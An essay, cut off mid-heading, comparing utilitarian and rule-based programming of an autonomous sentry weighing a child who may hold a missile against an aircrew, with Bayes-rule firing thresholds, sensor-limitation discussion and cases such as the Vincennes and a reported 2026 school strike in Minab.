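# Utilitarian and Rule-Based Programming of Autonomous Weapons: Many Lives Against One

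## The aircrew, the child and the choice given to the machine

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. The people who build and deploy it therefore have to decide in advance what it may attack and when it should hold fire. They can write those instructions in two broad ways. A utilitarian program compares the expected results of the available actions and picks the best. A rule-based program checks each action against permissions and prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking civilians, and some of its prohibitions may hold even when breaking them would save more people. The two programs would often select the same action, but they can differ when the choice is between many lives and one.

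Suppose a military transport aircraft is about to land. An armed autonomous sentry guards the approach, and its cameras pick up a child near the runway holding a long tube, which may be a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile or a length of drainpipe. No operator can respond in time, and the sentry's program has a few seconds to select one of three actions: fire on the child, hold fire, or warn the aircraft off.

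This is a thought experiment with invented numbers. The aircraft carries a crew of 8 in one version and 20 in the other. If the child really is attacking, the attack has a 0.5 chance of killing everyone aboard. Firing has a 0.9 chance of stopping a real attack, but it always kills the child. Against a real attacker, firing therefore cuts the crew's risk of death from 0.5 to 0.05. The thought experiment gives no figure for the warning. If a warning would get the aircraft clear in time, it is the best choice because nobody dies. The hard case is the one in which the aircraft is already too low and too slow to escape.

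The probability of hostility, *p*, is the probability that the child is about to attack the aircraft. The scenario leaves it unspecified on purpose, and the sentry's software has to estimate it from whatever the sensors supply. Much of the dispute between ethical theories is about the firing threshold, the value of *p* above which the machine should fire, and about whether any value is high enough.

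The numbers are made up, but commanders have faced similar predicaments. French, in *War and Technology*, recounts one from Somalia in 1992. Colonel Michael Campbell, a US Marine commanding a tank unit, had orders to destroy three enemy tanks on the outskirts of a poor civilian community. As the unit came into range, the enemy turrets turned towards it, and Campbell's subordinates urgently asked to fire first. Campbell refused. Then the hatches opened and Somali children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks during the night, and the children had been playing inside. Ten years earlier, during the Falklands War, Admiral Woodward had declined to shoot down an aircraft approaching the British fleet on an intercept course with an apparently hostile profile, although both the law and the rules of engagement allowed it. According to Defence in Depth's *AI in Defence of Uncertainty* (2019),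 the aircraft was a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro.

Both stories end well, which is partly why people tell them. Someone arguing for restraint would be unlikely to tell the story of a commander who held fire and lost a crew. The two cases still show that strong signs of hostility can be misleading, even when everyone nearby is sure of them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

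The definition given above follows the one that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, compares it with two related categories. A human-supervised autonomous weapon also picks its own targets, but a person watches and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Horowitz points out that if a homing munition "selects" the thing it steers into, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. Some people would go further and count the landmine as a prototype. Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, mentions this argument but notes that a mine cannot select anything, since it goes off under whoever treads on it.

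British doctrine defines autonomy much more strictly. Blount, in *War at a Distance?*, quotes a Ministry of Defence note that reserves the word "autonomous" for a system capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction" and choosing its own course of action. A system that follows pre-defined rules to a predictable result is only "automated". Beldon (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explains that a gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles does not meet this standard, because people have programmed its response to precisely defined conditions. The sentry in the aircrew case is autonomous in the American sense, whether or not it meets the British definition.

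Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, draws a more important distinction between acting autonomously and having autonomy. A weapon acts autonomously when it operates without oversight, using a framework that people gave it. Machine learning may extend that framework to situations its programmers never foresaw, but their goals and their view of which outcomes are good and bad still constrain it. A weapon that had autonomy could examine its own principles, reject some of them and write others. Bellaby thinks such a machine would be too unpredictable for any army to use, since it might disagree with its instructions. Bain, who adopts the distinction, reports that no current weapon system can create its own ethical framework and operate independently of humans.

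Like existing weapons, the sentry applies criteria that people have encoded. Asking what it should do about the child therefore means asking which criteria its programmers and commanders should have given it when they knew nothing about this child.

### Weapons that already fire without a human decision

Several defensive systems already work this way. The best known is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects warships against incoming missiles. An operator normally identifies the targets. When too many threats arrive at once, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the computer does the targeting and firing, and can stop it with an override. Horowitz reports that more than two dozen militaries besides the American one have similar close-in weapons, and that many variants have an automatic mode. Blount describes how Phalanx and C-RAM, a system that defends against rockets,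 artillery shells and mortar rounds, were used in Afghanistan, where a person had too little time to start a response to incoming fire. Bellaby puts Israel's Iron Dome anti-missile battery in the same group.

APA Blog's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) uses two systems to illustrate the difference between supervised and full autonomy. The US Navy's Aegis Combat System, in its Auto-Special mode, can go from observation to firing by itself, but a human supervisor can disengage it. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over a set area and searches for enemy radars, needs no supervisor.

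Nearly all of these weapons attack objects. A supersonic missile flying just above the sea towards a ship is clearly a threat, so nobody has to judge intent. But a criterion this narrow ignores the target's surroundings. Horowitz observes that the Harpy will destroy a radar whether it stands on a military base or on top of a school. The real weapon most like the imaginary sentry is a South Korean armed sentry robot. Bellaby classes it as automatic, with a trigger as simple as a person crossing a specific line. That rule doesn't distinguish a soldier with a missile from a child with a drainpipe, which is the harder task the machine is given in the aircrew case.

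Armed forces are moving towards that harder job. Hurley (2026), in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, describes the US Air Force's move towards widespread fielding of weapons that use artificial intelligence, most consequentially its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft designed to fly with piloted fighters. Pilots will have to give up some tactical work to them, but Hurley, a fighter pilot, would keep the decisive step in human hands. In one suggested arrangement, the machine contributes sensor data to help identify an aircraft, while a person declares it hostile and clears the shot. Present systems, Hurley writes, struggle to infer an adversary's intent, which is the difference between the two readings of the child with the tube.

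### Three kinds of ethical theory

Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice is the one with the best total outcome, counting everyone equally. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher who wrote its most famous defence, measured outcomes in happiness. It is a form of consequentialism, the view that results alone make an action right or wrong. Some utilitarians, called act utilitarians, judge each act by its outcome, so the order to the sentry would come from a sum of expected deaths. Others, called rule utilitarians, judge rules instead, so the right act is the one required by the rules whose general adoption has the best outcome, even if a particular shot would have done more good. Bellaby describes utilitarianism as an "ethical balance sheet", and it would appeal to a programmer because it already looks like arithmetic.

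Deontology starts from duties. It typically includes deontological constraints, which prohibit a kind of act, such as killing a person who poses no threat, even when doing it would save more lives. Bain summarizes the theory as acting on one's duty regardless of context or consequences. That description fits Immanuel Kant, whose moral rules were absolute, better than it fits W. D. Ross, the twentieth-century British philosopher who held that one duty can give way to a stronger one. Deontologists also commonly permit force against an attacker, so their judgment of this case depends heavily on whether the child is one.

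Virtue ethics focuses on character and on what a just, brave or compassionate person would do. Campbell's hesitation in front of the tanks is the sort of conduct it treats as virtuous. A machine has no character in the ordinary sense, but *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* suggests a way to apply the idea to machines. A robot does not fear for its own safety, so when in doubt it can hold fire where a human soldier might rightly shoot in self-defence. This is a good argument about a sentry that guards only itself, but in the aircrew case the crew, not the sentry, bears the risk of holding fire.

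### How the case differs from the trolley problem

The aircrew case resembles the trolley problem, a famous puzzle about killing one person to save several. A runaway trolley is heading for five people tied to the track. A bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge into its path. Many people accept the first killing but recoil from the second, although both sacrifice one person to save five, and philosophers have argued for decades about why. The puzzle now also appears in the debate over driverless cars. Bellaby retells a version in which a child trips at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

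Some writers on war reject such examples. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, sees a clear resemblance between the trolley problem and military calculations of collateral damage, the civilian harm that planners expect from a strike, and treats the problem as an early form of algorithmic reasoning. APA Blog's *Deadly Drones, Killer Trollies* (2022) goes further and accuses modern moral philosophy of complicity in civilian deaths from American remote warfare, on the ground that stylised cases reduce complex moral and political questions to "God's-eye judgements" about who is liable to be killed. Such a serious charge would need evidence that philosophers' examples changed what targeting staff did. As a warning about the method, though, it is fair, because nobody gives a real sentry figures such as 0.5 and 0.9, and a story that begins with a child on a camera feed leaves out how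 the war came to be there.

Even as a stylised case, the aircrew example differs from the trolley problem, in which killing one bystander saves five people. If the child is attacking, the child is the source of the danger, and killing the child will probably remove it. If the child is not attacking, there is no danger and the shot saves nobody. "Many lives against one" is therefore slightly misleading. The programmer is choosing between two possible mistakes, killing a harmless child and leaving a crew exposed to a real attacker, and has to decide how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other.

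The child's moral position is also much harder to settle than that of the bystander on the side track. Someone who poses an unjust threat may be what philosophers call liable, meaning that they have lost the right not to be harmed. It is unclear whether this can be true of a child, perhaps one following an adult's orders.

The sentry case also involves uncertainty. The bystander at the switch knows who will die on each track because the puzzle stipulates it, but the sentry's program has only *p*. Even if it reads the child correctly, the missile may miss anyway, or the shot may not stop it. This is awkward for theories worked out on cases with known facts. A ban on killing innocent people is clear when everyone knows who is innocent, but as it stands it doesn't cover a person who has a 70% chance of being innocent.

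Finally, the five people on the track in the trolley problem are usually strangers to the bystander, whereas the aircrew are soldiers on the sentry's own side. Commanders owe their own people protection, and the sentry is at the airfield to provide it. But soldiers also carry risks that a child does not, and the law of war forbids attacks on civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. Act utilitarianism gives none of this any weight in itself. Lee, in *An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, does not regard such weapons as inherently unethical, but says that when defending friendly forces may kill civilians, a human with the proper authority must take an active part in setting the limits on civilian deaths. With only seconds available at the runway, that person would have to set the limits before the aircraft began its approach.

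## How the machine estimates whether the child is hostile

Whichever ethical theory the sentry's programmers choose, the software first has to determine whether the figure by the runway is a child, whether the tube is a missile, whether the child is about to fire it at the aircraft, and who else is close enough to be hurt. A utilitarian calculation requires the answers as probabilities. A rule against killing harmless people also depends on the answers, because they determine whether the rule covers this child. The law of war presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, but the software would still have to estimate how much doubt there is.

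No sensor measures any of this directly. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper from the British disarmament group Article 36, explains that a weapon aimed at people would track contours, features or gestures as proxies for a human being. Proxies for military objects can be crude, and *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, describes them for each type of sensor. On an ordinary camera, software has trouble distinguishing a truck from a tank among trees. Thermal imaging shows heat and movement, but a tank and a school bus are both large, warm and moving. A radar-homing munition such as the Harpy detects only the radar signal. At the runway, a thermal camera might show a small warm body holding a cold tube, which could equally be the missile or the drainpipe.

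### Recognising an object and inferring an intention

The child, the tube and the bystanders are there to be detected. The intention has to be inferred. If only a real missile could endanger the aircraft, the probability of hostility is a product of two terms:

*p* = (probability that the tube is a missile) × (probability that the child is about to fire it, if it is one)

The second term cannot be more than 1, so *p* cannot exceed the probability that the tube is a missile. Suppose the software assigns a 90% probability to the tube being a missile, but only half of the children found holding a missile in that area are about to use it. The others might have picked it up in a field or be carrying it for an adult. Then *p* is 0.45, and a program that used the object detector's 0.9 as *p* would set it at twice the correct value.

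Object recognition is the more advanced of the two. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, writes that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, and that some existing platforms recognise gestures of surrender such as raised hands. Wood defends autonomous weapons, but the small armed drone in one of his examples identifies combat dress with high reliability and weapons with only medium reliability. It is expected to kill three to five civilians in an enemy headquarters because its software mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood made up these error rates for the sake of argument, but they are plausible, and a drainpipe looks at least as much like a missile as a mop does like a rifle.

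Wood also thinks that much of the problem of judging intention can be reduced to object recognition. The software would check whether someone is armed and whether the weapon points at friendly forces. Where fighters wear no uniform, it would often have to hold fire until a person did something violent. This is sensible for a man with a rifle but works less well for a lookout or someone calling in mortar fire on a mobile phone. Wood accepts that a cautious program would treat such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. In the aircrew case, the conclusive evidence may be the launch, which is too late. The child might aim the tube at the aircraft a little earlier, but that would not be conclusive, because children also point things at aircraft for fun.

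Software that estimates hostility from more than visible weapons usually relies on movement. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025), who work for a German sensor manufacturer and a Fraunhofer research institute, describe how such a system might guard a military camp. Their scenario is a design sketch, not a field trial. An airborne sensor watches several square kilometres around the camp. People appear so small in its images that the software finds them by their motion and can classify them only roughly, by size. It then compares their speed and direction with the normal pattern of life in the area.

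In the scenario, a group approaches the inner perimeter. The software gives high confidence to "moving people", but it gives similar scores to playing and running, and a lower though still serious score to digging, since anyone digging near a military camp might be burying a bomb. An officer turns a closer camera on the group and finds children playing, and the system recommends asking the local police to escort them away. At the same moment, another camera shows armed people in a truck heading straight for the camp. Movement alone had marked both groups as unusual. A better picture distinguished them by showing play and weapons, but the officer still had to infer what each group meant to do.

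A second scenario by Anneken and colleagues deals with bystanders. An enemy armoured vehicle stops beside a school, and the software advises that it is not a permissible target there. It then detects movement around the vehicle that is too far away to identify. A small drone flies closer and finds wounded soldiers. The aircrew case stipulates that a shot kills only the child, but a real sentry would have to check for a second child behind the first.

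American forces have already chosen targets by their patterns of behaviour, with people making the decision. Bellaby describes "signature strikes", in which the attackers do not know who the target is but the target's conduct matches a profile they associate with militants. Judging such a profile requires knowing how many militants and how many other people fit it, and Bayes' rule combines the two.

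### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, shows how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Its starting point is the base rate, which is how common hostility is before the detector says anything about this child. Suppose that 1 in 100 such children is hostile. Suppose also that the detector is right 95% of the time for hostile and non-hostile children alike, so it raises an alarm for 95% of the hostile ones and, wrongly, for 5% of the rest. Then, after an alarm:

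*p* = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05)

*p* = 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.16

If 100 out of 10,000 children are hostile, a detector that is 95% accurate flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 who are not hostile, which is 495 children. About 84% of the 590 children it flags are therefore not hostile.

People who meet this sort of problem for the first time often answer 95%. They confuse the probability of an alarm if the child is hostile, which is 0.95, with the probability that the child is hostile if there is an alarm, which is 0.16. The alarm still raises *p* sixteenfold. If there is no alarm, *p* falls to about 0.0005, or roughly 1 in 1,900.

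The next table gives *p* after an alarm for other base rates and accuracy levels, again assuming the detector is equally accurate for both groups.

| Hostile children among those observed | 90% accurate | 95% accurate | 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

When hostile children are rare, most of the improvement has to come from reducing false alarms. With a base rate of 1 in 100, a detector that caught every hostile child but flagged 5% of the others would give a *p* of 0.17, hardly better than before. If it caught 95% of hostile children and flagged only 1% of the others, *p* would be 0.49.

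The base rate is probably the hardest number to obtain. "Such children" might mean all children near this runway, children holding tubes near any runway in a war zone, or children holding tubes here on the day after an attack. Each group has its own base rate, and somebody has to choose among them. The choice also limits what counts as new evidence. If the 1 in 100 already refers to children with tubes, detecting a tube doesn't justify raising *p* again.

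### Calibration, unfamiliar scenes and deception

A program is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Among children to whom it gives a *p* of 0.7, about 70% should be hostile. A program can be well calibrated without being able to tell hostile children from the others, as it would be if it gave every child in the example a *p* of 0.01. Calibration still matters a great deal because the sentry will compare *p* with a firing threshold. If only 40% of children scored at 0.8 are hostile, a sentry with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 will fire at them even though their actual chance of being hostile is below the threshold.

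Calibration can fail even when the detector has not changed. Engineers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of each kind of example. If half the children in the training data are hostile, an alarm from the 95% detector means a *p* of 0.95, as the bottom row of the table shows. At a runway where 1 in 100 children is hostile, the same alarm means a *p* of 0.16. Engineers can correct for the difference if they know the new base rate, but software that still uses 0.95 at the runway will greatly overestimate the probability that a child is hostile.

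A classifier may also be shown kinds of objects that were not in its training data. Anneken and colleagues trained a ship classifier on the 20 most common classes in a database of naval ships, then ran it on a photograph of a whaling boat, which apparently belonged to none of them. The top score was 28% for "training ship", which they count as more or less civilian, followed by 20% for "patrol boat", which is military. They covered parts of the image at random to see how the scores changed, and found that the harpoon raised the military score. The low scores were useful here because they gave the operator a reason to look again. But a classifier can also give a high score to a kind of object it was never trained on. And even with the low scores, a weapon programmed to accept the highest one would have classified the whaler as a training ship.

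An enemy, unlike a whaler, may be trying to cause the mistake. Bellaby notes how easily people have defeated facial recognition, and a detector with 95% accuracy may do worse against people who know it is there, who might, for example, wrap the missile in a carpet. If such tricks cut the detection of hostile children from 95% to 50%, *p* drops to 0.09 after an alarm and rises tenfold to 0.005 after no alarm, so both results become less informative. The enemy could also use decoys. If adults hand drainpipes to nine harmless children for every real attacker, and the detector flags those children as often as it flags attackers, *p* after an alarm falls to about 0.07. A sentry that keeps firing will then kill a lot of children, which may be what the enemy wants.

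Armed forces would struggle to check any of these figures in the field. Someone can examine the tube after a shot, but nobody can find out for certain what a dead child was going to do. The cases are also rare, and even if they had reliably established the intentions of 100 flagged children, an observed rate of 16% would be consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 23%.

### What another look is worth

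The sentry can check a doubtful alarm by taking a second reading. Suppose it has another sensor, also 95% accurate, whose errors are independent of the first sensor's. If the second sensor also raises an alarm, *p* goes from 0.16 to 0.78. If it doesn't, *p* returns to 0.01, because the two readings cancel out.

Of the 590 flagged children, 495 are harmless, and the second sensor would clear about 470 of them. It would also wrongly clear about 5 of the 95 attackers. If the sentry would otherwise have fired after a single alarm, pausing for the second check saves about 470 harmless children from being shot. However, it also lets about 5 attackers through and gives the other 90 time to act while the sentry is checking.

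Another observation helps most when its errors are independent of those in the first. A second frame from the same camera, showing the same drainpipe in the same light, will probably produce the same error, and a hundred such frames may be worth little more than one. The closer camera in the camp scenario was useful because it gave a different view at a higher resolution. Anneken and colleagues accordingly let the officer postpone a decision to gather more information. The officer has time for this, but the sentry has only a few seconds, during which the aircraft keeps descending. A second look is worth taking only if it could change the decision and will come in time to act on. Programmers could make a timely second look more likely by having the sentry start observing people well before an aircraft is due.

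### Sharkey's objection and the comparison with soldiers

The calculations above assume that the machine's detector is right 95% of the time. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and campaigner against autonomous weapons, saw no prospect of such a detector. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he argued that robots lack three things they would need to separate combatants from civilians. The first is adequate sensors, since cameras, lasers and infrared might establish that something is human, but not much else. The second is a definition of a civilian that programmers could put into code, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. The third is the common sense and battlefield awareness that a soldier uses to make up for the lack of the other two.

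The point about sensors is the most dated. Sharkey expected machines to have some limited ability to discriminate, in narrow conditions, within fifty years. Fourteen years later, Wood described machines as already able to recognize uniforms. The other two points have held up better. Even a perfect image of the child would not show whether this is an attack, and a person would use all sorts of background knowledge to decide, such as whether the school has just let out or a plumber has been working nearby.

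Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that soldiers make these mistakes too. Wood argues that when fighters wear no uniform and nobody is shooting, human troops can hardly distinguish them from civilians either. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew within range of enemy aircraft. People who fear for their lives are tempted to interpret an ambiguous signal as an attack. A machine has no such fear, so it could wait for a second reading.

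Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) objects that emotion also restrains people, because a soldier who identifies with another human being will be more reluctant to harm that person. When a former Pentagon official praised robots for not being hungry or afraid and for never forgetting their orders, Sharkey joked that the same was true of a landmine and of his washing machine. The joke is fair, since an absence of fear doesn't improve perception. But the defenders' point is that a calm machine can use extra time. Even with a poor detector, it may do better than a frightened person with the same detector, provided that more time brings better evidence. In the aircrew case, waiting may bring no new evidence before the launch.

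### The strike on the school in Minab

Wrong information can also enter a targeting system long before it points a sensor at anyone. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while the headline of Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gives 123 children. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled intelligence and command platform, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

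The press account comes largely from unnamed officials familiar with a Pentagon investigation. In *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) draws on Bloomberg's reporting to explain that the school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Walls and separate entrances had since divided the two, and a playground had been added, but American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American coverage, satellite images from 2018 showed bright walls and a football pitch, and analysts recorded the changes in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

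Accounts differ on who should have caught the error. Officials told reporters that some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson quoted by 凤凰网 said the company is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for identifying flaws in the intelligence. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, so outsiders could not check how much Maven contributed, who reviewed the target or what warnings they had.

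None of these accounts describes an autonomous weapon choosing the school. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, which is closer to what the accounts describe. In terms of Bayes' rule, the reported failure was that the targeting staff began with a very high probability that the site was military, and the evidence that should have lowered it was stored in another system. The sentry would make the same kind of mistake if its database listed everyone near the runway as a likely attacker, however good its cameras were.

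Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied existing practice. He was more concerned with whether anyone checks the result afterwards than with whether a human or a machine decides. For the sentry, this would mean recording every child it flagged, including those it spared, and sending someone to find out what each had been holding.

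## How a utilitarian rule adds up the lives

An act utilitarian program uses the probability of hostility to find the action with the lowest expected death toll. For each action, it multiplies the number of people who would die in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds the results. For example, a 0.5 chance of losing a crew of 8 comes to 4 expected deaths. Each death adds 1 to the sum, whether it is a crew member's or the child's. The simplest version counts only deaths.

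### The firing threshold

Let *n* be the number of crew, *q* the chance that a real attack kills them all, and *s* the chance that firing stops a real attack. In the aircrew case, *q* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.9.

If the sentry holds fire, the crew die only if the child is hostile and the attack succeeds:

expected deaths from holding fire = *p* × *q* × *n*

If the sentry fires, the child dies for certain. The crew may die as well, but only if the child is hostile, the shot fails to stop the attack and the attack succeeds:

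expected deaths from firing = 1 + *p* × *q* × (1 − *s*) × *n*

The program should fire when holding fire would cost more lives:

*p* × *q* × *n* > 1 + *p* × *q* × (1 − *s*) × *n*

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves *p* × *q* × *s* × *n* > 1. The left side is now the number of crew members the shot will save on average, and the 1 on the right is the child. Dividing by *n* × *q* × *s* gives the firing threshold:

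*p* > 1 / (*n* × *q* × *s*)

For the crew of 8, the threshold is 1/3.6, or about 0.28. For the crew of 20, it is 1/9, or about 0.11.

A single alarm from the 95% detector puts *p* at 0.16 (0.161 before rounding), which lies between the two thresholds. With 8 people aboard, holding fire results in 0.64 expected deaths and firing results in 1.06, so the sentry does not shoot the child. With 20 aboard and the same child, tube and evidence, holding fire results in 1.61 expected deaths and firing results in 1.16, so it shoots.

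If the same alarm went off at 100 separate landings of the larger aircraft, a sentry that always held fire would lose about 161 crew members on average. A sentry that always fired would lose about 16 and kill 100 children, about 84 of them harmless. An act utilitarian who counts only deaths has to prefer the sentry that always fires, because 116 deaths are fewer than 161.

For a crew of only 2, the threshold for firing is 1.11. No probability can exceed 1, so the sentry would never fire. It would let the child launch the missile even if the attack were certain, because the shot would save only 0.9 of a life on average and take one. Most people think it permissible to kill an attacker to save a single victim, but the rule gives an attacker's life the same weight as anyone else's.

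The other two figures matter as much as the size of the crew. If the larger aircraft carried flares that cut the attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold would rise from 0.11 to 0.56, and the sentry would not fire on the child. Better protection for the aircraft therefore also makes the sentry less likely to fire on children near the runway.

### Adding a warning and a second look

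So far the program has compared only holding fire and firing. Suppose the sentry can also warn the aircraft off, and the warning causes 0.1 expected deaths. For example, there could be a 1 in 200 chance that an abrupt climb at low speed ends in a crash that kills all 20 people aboard. At a *p* of 0.16, the warning is far better than holding fire (1.61 expected deaths) or firing (1.16).

The list of options can matter more than the weights given to each life. No change in the weights could make firing the better choice here, because the attack might still go ahead after a shot. Firing therefore leaves 0.16 expected crew deaths, compared with 0.1 for the warning. Even a program that gave the child's life no value would warn the crew of 20. But if warning were not on its list, a program would shoot even if it valued the child's life the same as everyone else's.

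If the warning only halved the attack's chance of success and still carried the 0.1 risk of a crash, it would result in 0.91 expected deaths, still fewer than firing would. The program would then warn for any *p* between 0.02 and about 0.23, and fire above that.

The sentry could also take a second reading from an independent sensor. If it fires only when both sensors raise an alarm, the expected deaths for the crew of 20 fall to 0.43, provided the check finishes before any launch. Checking would still lead to fewer expected deaths than firing at once unless about 60% of attackers launched during the check.

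Someone has to list these actions and enter the penalty for each one correctly. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) describes a small humanoid robot that predicts the results of its plans and gives bad outcomes negative scores. Nallur calls the robot's sense of ethics extremely fragile, because a small change in the code, even a typo, could completely reverse its priorities. If a programmer entered the warning's penalty as 10 instead of 0.1, the sentry would shoot the child.

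### What else the sum could count

Utilitarians care about well-being, and deaths are only a rough measure of it. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer who founded modern utilitarianism, set out a fuller method in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. It lists seven features that determine the value of a pleasure or pain:

- intensity
- duration
- certainty
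- propinquity, or how soon it comes
- fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- purity, the chance that the opposite kind will not follow
- extent, the number of people affected

Bentham's procedure is to add up one person's immediate and later pleasures, subtract their immediate and later pains, do the same for everyone else affected, and sum the results. He did not expect anyone to follow it strictly before every moral judgment, but thought people should keep it in mind and come as close to it as they could.

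The threshold formula uses only certainty and extent. A fuller program could use the other features too, and its answer can change when it does. If the child's death has a weight of *c* and each crew member's death a weight of *k*, the threshold becomes:

*p* > *c* / (*k* × *n* × *q* × *s*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the child has 70 years left to live and each crew member has 45. Counting years of life instead of lives raises the threshold for the crew of 20 from 0.11 to 0.17, so the sentry now spares the child. By contrast, the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) assigns the same value to preventing any expected death, whatever the person's age, and tells analysts to make no adjustment even when a measure mainly affects infants or the elderly.

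The same guidance counts a serious injury as 0.105 of a death, a severe one as 0.266 and a critical one as 0.593. If a crashing aircraft would also seriously injure 12 people on the ground, together they would count as 1.26 deaths, which lowers the thresholds slightly but changes neither decision. The fractions have a larger effect if the sentry can wound instead of kill, because the program would then use the weapon more often. If a shot would cause a severe injury instead of a death, the threshold for the crew of 8 would fall from 0.28 to 0.07, and the sentry would shoot a child it had previously spared.

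Grief makes no difference if every death causes the same amount, since it multiplies both sides of the sum equally. It matters only if people would grieve more or less for the child than for a crew member. A program that counted this difference would also protect an orphan less than a child with a large family. This follows from the theory, but few people would want to program a weapon that way.

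Killing a child may also lead to more violence later. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found that civilian casualties in Afghanistan led to more insurgent attacks. According to PRI (2013), each incident brought an average of six more clashes. If one person died in every 12 of those clashes, shooting the child would cause an extra half a death on average, enough to stop the sentry from firing to protect the crew of 20. But Condra and colleagues found no similar reaction in Iraq, so a programmer could not assume that the Afghan figure applies to another war. If losing the aircraft also led to 10 later deaths, perhaps because supplies failed to reach a besieged garrison, the sentry would fire to protect either crew.

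The next table compares the thresholds under these assumptions. All the weights except the injury fraction are invented.

| What the program counts | Threshold, crew of 8 | Threshold, crew of 20 | Decision at *p* = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 0.28 | 0.11 | Hold for 8, fire for 20 |
| Years of life (70 for the child, 45 for each crew member) | 0.43 | 0.17 | Hold for both |
| Twelve serious injuries on the ground if the aircraft crashes | 0.24 | 0.10 | Hold for 8, fire for 20 |
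| Grief (0.5 for the child, 0.2 for each crew member) | 0.35 | 0.14 | Hold for 8, fire for 20 |
| Half a later death if the sentry shoots the child | 0.42 | 0.17 | Hold for both |
| Ten later deaths if the aircraft is lost | 0.12 | 0.07 | Fire for both |
| Double weight for the sentry's own side | 0.14 | 0.06 | Fire for both |

### Extra weight for one's own side

Years of life, injuries, grief and later deaths are all parts of the outcome, and a utilitarian can count them for everyone by the same standard. The last row of the table instead doubles the value of the crew's lives. This violates utilitarian impartiality because it gives the same loss a different value depending on who suffers it.

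If the child's own side had programmed the sentry with the same preference, it would double the child's weight instead, and the thresholds would rise to 0.56 and 0.22. Given the same evidence, one sentry would fire for both crews and the other would fire for neither. Each would serve its owner's interests, but they could not both produce the best outcome for everyone.

A utilitarian can still favour the crew indirectly. If pilots refused to fly because their army would not protect them, more people might die, and those deaths would belong in the sum. But someone would have to estimate how many deaths that would be, and the possibility of such deaths doesn't justify doubling the weight of every crew member.

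Other theories allow some partiality, though the argument for it is disputed. McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, examines a defence of partiality by Asa Kasher, an adviser to an Israeli military college, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general. They wrote that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform" whose life is as precious as anyone else's. McMahan replies that this shows only that a soldier's life counts equally, not more. Their argument therefore supports a weight of 1 in the formula.

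Kasher and Yadlin's other argument is that a state has stronger duties to people under its effective control than to people outside it. In reply, McMahan compares the state to a mother who sends her son on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even at the expense of bystanders. Her duty to protect him does not give him permission to harm them. The argument also fits the aircrew case poorly, because if the army controls the land around its runway, the child is under its control as well.

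### Winter's proposal

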